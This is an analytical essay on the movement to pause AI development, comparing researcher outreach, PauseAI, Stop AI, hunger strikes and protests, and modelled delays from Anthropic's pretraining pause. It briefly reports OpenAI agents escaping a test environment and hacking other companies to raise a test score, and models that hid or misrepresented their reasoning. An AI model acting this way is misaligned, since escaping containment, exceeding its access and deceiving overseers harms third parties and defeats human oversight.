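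The signatures don't show how many of these people had been persuaded and how many already agreed and finally had a chance to say so. A more obvious influence was OpenAI's disclosure, a week before the letter, that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, which means a warning shot achieved within days what years of argument had not.

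The companies had their own reasons to welcome the letter. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Amodei signed it. A limit that binds everyone hurts a company less than stopping alone, so an executive can sincerely support one while continuing to race. The New York legislator Alex Bores complained that OpenAI was at the same time trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

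Some employees went further that autumn. Jacob Coxon said in September that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. But he stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. The two agreed about the danger and still chose differently, whereas lc's argument more or less assumes that accepting the danger settles what a researcher should do.

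*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources described models that were hard to contain in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. The article doesn't give the share of staff who want training to stop, but it suggests that what employees saw in their own tests did much to persuade them.

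Refusing to release a model is also very different from refusing to build it. If the company keeps the model for its own research, the public sees slower progress while AI development continues at the same pace. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) proposes something very close to lc's idea. He calls it "lab advocacy", which means trying to get the companies to pause or slow down sharply within 6 to 12 months, without government involvement. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that would take too long. Jurkovic still saw a shortage of people doing lab advocacy more than four years after lc begged someone to found an organisation.

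### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

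This is not a victory for lc's argument, because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to go more slowly because he thinks careful companies can make the risk very small. The first reason he gives in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

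Staff opinion may have helped. According to Fortune, Anthropic had pointed out by early September that many employees and some senior leaders had signed the July letter, and had promised to say more about how it would contribute. But Amodei also signed the letter, so it is hard to tell whether staff persuaded the leadership or the other way around.

Amodei describes one way scarce talent influences companies. When recruits choose Anthropic over other firms, he asks them to tell those firms which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says the firms almost always become more interested in those practices. He is praising his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible, and outreach workers could use it. It should work best for safeguards that a company can adopt while continuing to compete.

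The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Eli Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress that would have followed a November start still happens.

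Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next ones. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of accelerating AI research to test such a waiting period, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

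| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

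These are forecasts of unprecedented events, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. Their relative sizes are more useful than the exact numbers. They suggest that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it, would do more than the six-week delay, because it limits how quickly each model can help build its successor. An employee might slow AI more by pressing for a longer waiting period than by resigning.

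If everyone at Anthropic stopped for good, Amodei's figures imply a competitor would reach the same point within a few months. If every American lab stopped, Chinese developers might need 6 to 12 months to catch up, or longer if they rely on distilling American models. By lc's reasoning, that delay would still be well worth having. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

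In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". This applies the replaceability argument to a whole country, and it too depends on what particular people would do if asked. Z.ai, a Chinese company, was the only one of the eight developers compared by the Future of Life Institute whose chief executive signed the October 2025 call for a ban.

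## PauseAI and later protests compared with lc's proposal

lc did not propose a public campaign. When a reader pointed to groups already working on AI governance, lc asked whether they were trying to win over uninvolved people or to get DeepMind's employees to stop working so hard on AGI. Plenty of people were raising awareness, lc wrote in the comments on the post, but that was "not really the goal" of the strategy. The best-known campaigns to slow AI since then have nevertheless been public. Their organisers want governments and companies to impose the restraint that lc hoped researchers would choose for themselves.

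### The pause letter, the TIME article and PauseAI

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

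Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME that month, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to enforce the ban even if that meant bombing a data centre. This is much closer to Israel's campaign against the Iranian bomb than anything lc proposed, though Yudkowsky was asking states rather than activists to use force.

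Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that May. He has said *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, first made him worry about AI. lc plays no part in that account, so lc's post looks like a precursor of the protest movement rather than a cause.

The letter and the TIME article are more likely influences. In *Alistair's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alistair quotes Yudkowsky to describe the problem and the letter to propose a solution. He then lists actions that might bring about a pause, mostly taken from the British climate movement. They include pickets at AI offices, mass protests, and strikes by AI developers and researchers, the people lc wanted to talk to.

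### Whom each campaign tries to persuade

PauseAI calls for a global pause on research into the most advanced AI systems until people know how to build powerful AI safely. At its London march in February 2026, the immediate demand was that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international regulation.

Stop AI goes further. TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* describes it as a nonviolent civil resistance group that wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its co-founder Guido Reichstadter had already been arrested once for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices.

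| | lc's proposal | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers at leading laboratories | The public, policymakers and chief executives | AI companies and the public |
| Demand | Leave AGI work, or push for safety from inside | A global pause until powerful AI can be built safely | A permanent ban on AGI |
| Tactics | Private conversations and help with changing careers | Marches, lobbying and public information | Blockades and hunger strikes |
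| How it might slow AI | Laboratories lose people and ideas | Public pressure produces binding rules | Disruption makes the danger hard to ignore |

A law, unlike a resignation, also applies to whoever would have taken the job, so PauseAI can answer the replaceability objection, at least where the law applies. But PauseAI needs one government to act, and then others, whereas lc could begin with an hour on Discord.

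The two approaches also face different kinds of ignorance in their audiences. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour designed a campaign for ControlAI, a group that warns policymakers directly about the extinction risk. He complains that most AI policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuading people, and so worry too much about looking respectable.

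Alfour's argument is a good reply to the reader of lc's post who wanted safety advocates to stay moderate so that officials would trust them in an emergency. That trust is worth little if advocates keep it by never mentioning the emergency. But the argument doesn't carry over to the laboratories, where people have usually heard the warnings. The OpenAI employee who opposed a pause already accepted that superintelligence was dangerous. lc's outreach workers would have to change that person's mind, and a march is a poor way to do it.

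### The hunger strikes of 2025

In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, as did Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, outside DeepMind's offices in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were taking part.

Trazzi's appeal had much in common with lc's. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. More narrowly, he asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to promise to halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do so.

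That request avoids much of the replaceability problem, because DeepMind would stop only if its rivals did. Trazzi was in effect asking DeepMind to announce that it would copy its rivals, which is the best strategy in Grace's game when the chance of disaster is 50%. By the following February, according to PauseAI, Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle. This is weaker than a promise to halt, and there is no evidence that Trazzi's fast influenced him.

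Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protest, but neither company responded. Reichstadter said he was resisting a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race, language sharply at odds with Byrnes's earlier advice to treat AI researchers as future allies.

Effective altruists disagreed about whether any of this helped. In the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter predicted that such protests would mostly reach people who already agreed. He or she also feared that attention would encourage others to harm themselves, and reported the post to the moderators. Another commenter was undecided about hunger strikes but thought effective altruists were much too quick to call them useless. The press coverage counts against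 the first commenter's prediction but not against the worry about imitation, and another man began a hunger strike outside Anthropic the following year.

### How big the protests became

When Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI's first British protest, outside DeepMind's London office in 2023, one other person came. That person, Joseph Miller, is now the director of PauseAI UK and told the story to a local newspaper (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people.

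On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI counted more than 300 people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and reports that another organiser, Pull the Plug, claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

Attendance at PauseAI's next big London march, on 21 November, is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts it at around 1,000. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, from Anadolu Agency, a much more established outlet, says only that hundreds marched. Hundreds more joined a separate march on 5 December, which Pull the Plug organised with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

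American protests were more widespread. On 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, the nonprofit Irreplaceable held a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development, with rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had founded Irreplaceable that August with the stated purpose of giving "voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and winning federal legislation.

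On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) names Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left the company in September, as one of them. Protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. After the crowd had thinned, police handcuffed at least four people for blocking the lobby doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that Reichstadter was one of the four or more people handcuffed.

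Police in New York arrested at least four more people that day for blocking the Nasdaq building in Times Square. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that these protesters instead feared pension funds would lose money when an AI bubble burst, and objected to the military's use of Claude. Fully addressing both complaints would not require delaying AGI.

The February march in London was just as mixed. Transformer's reporter met people who worried about data centres and water, and an illustrator with a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI instead of a ban. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a case against Apple over its app prices barely mentioned AI. A coalition this broad is easier to enlarge than a group limited to people who fear superintelligence, but as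 it grows, its size becomes a weaker measure of support for a pause.

Some of these allies might slow AI anyway. Companies need data centres to train their models, so a campaign that blocked enough of them to protect local water supplies would delay capabilities research, whatever its members believed about AGI. It would have to block them in many places at once, or companies would build elsewhere. Winning payments for illustrators would make training data more expensive but probably do little else to slow research.

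### Does nonviolent resistance need a large movement?

One objection to lc in 2022 was that nonviolent resistance fails without a large movement behind it. This is a better objection to Stop AI than to lc. Outreach doesn't need a large movement, because each researcher who leaves or withholds a result has some effect, however small. Four people who block a lobby for part of an afternoon have almost no effect unless others take up their cause.

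AI protests are tiny by the usual benchmark. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, and found that they almost never failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 times the highest attendance figure for the November march. This is a harsh comparison, because PauseAI wants a policy rather than a revolution, and movements have won new regulations with far fewer people. Still, the movement has been too small to show what a large one could do.

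Several activists look to the climate movement for ways to grow their own. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that one of the climate movement's main lessons was the value of varied tactics. Some climate groups tried to change public opinion, while others pushed for specific measures.

There is some evidence that disruptive groups can help moderate ones. Rogers and other researchers surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group. If AI protest works the same way, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable, and might even do the same for someone who wanted to talk privately with a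 researcher. But the survey covered the general public, and Byrnes was worried about people who work at AI companies, who may well react differently.

*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues more directly for escalation. In its account, researchers and campaigners warn of the harm, powerful interests ignore them, and campaigners move on to demonstrations and then to direct action against the source of the harm. This is a fair description of how movements escalate, but the argument is incomplete because the failure of warnings does not show that blockades will succeed.

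### Attention, law and speed

The protests have clearly won attention, and PauseAI has gained supporters, but laws that protesters can take credit for are much harder to find. In February Miller complained that the British government had passed no new AI safety legislation or even held a consultation. According to Mills, officials were still debating in December where mandatory oversight should begin.

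There is also no good evidence that protest has slowed any company down. The case that most looks like an exception is Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on the eighth day of a hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. Elliot Callender, 22, began the strike on 23 November. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop training and developing AI, and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

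But Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and he rejected the halt that Callender wanted. Callender evidently did not consider it a victory either, because he was still refusing food two days later.

### Warning shots and the people who explain them

Many people in AI safety have hoped that a warning shot would convince people whom argument could not. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* explains why it might not. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents regularly find a string of earlier warnings that people ignored because nothing terrible followed at once and they had reasons to carry on. Each incident that everyone survives can make the next one seem more normal. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that almost nobody was planning how to respond to one.

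The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July 2026, tested both arguments. The staff letter a week later suggests that it moved people inside the industry quickly. People outside reacted more slowly. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from after the incident, describes a society that was "still mostly not waking up", although its author thought the escape might yet be the jolt that politicians needed.

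Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI within days in September, after stories about rogue agents and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks" and gave much of the credit for the sign-ups to Coxon, who had just said publicly that AI researchers sincerely believed AI could kill everyone.

Signing up takes little effort, and Miller is not a neutral judge. The news about agents was still fresh, so nobody can separate its effect from Coxon's. But the delay of almost two months suggests that the incident alone was not enough, and that people responded when someone from inside the industry told them what it meant.

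If so, lc undervalued outreach as a way to find former insiders who will speak for a public campaign. Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do Coxon's work, but PauseAI could not easily have found another speaker able to say "I built this and it frightens me", which no career activist can. Private persuasion may therefore do more to slow AI by providing such speakers than by depriving the labs of staff. This depends on the researchers being willing to speak publicly, and most people who change jobs are not.

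### Urgency and drastic measures

By 2 December Callender was on his tenth day without food. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) used Callender's protest to ask whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures, and found a gap between its members' sense of urgency and their openness to such tactics.

lc had complained of something similar in 2022, when people who expected to die at the hands of AI would not even try to talk its builders out of it. The two complaints are not equally strong. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has good reason to look for ways to delay it, but no reason to choose the most painful one. A person who puts the chance of doom at 95% can consistently refuse to join a hunger strike, if they think it will fail or will make researchers stop listening.

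Someone with the same beliefs who never tries a conversation is much harder to excuse, because a conversation risks little more than embarrassment. lc did try one, but left somebody else to found the organisation, so the complaint applies to lc too.
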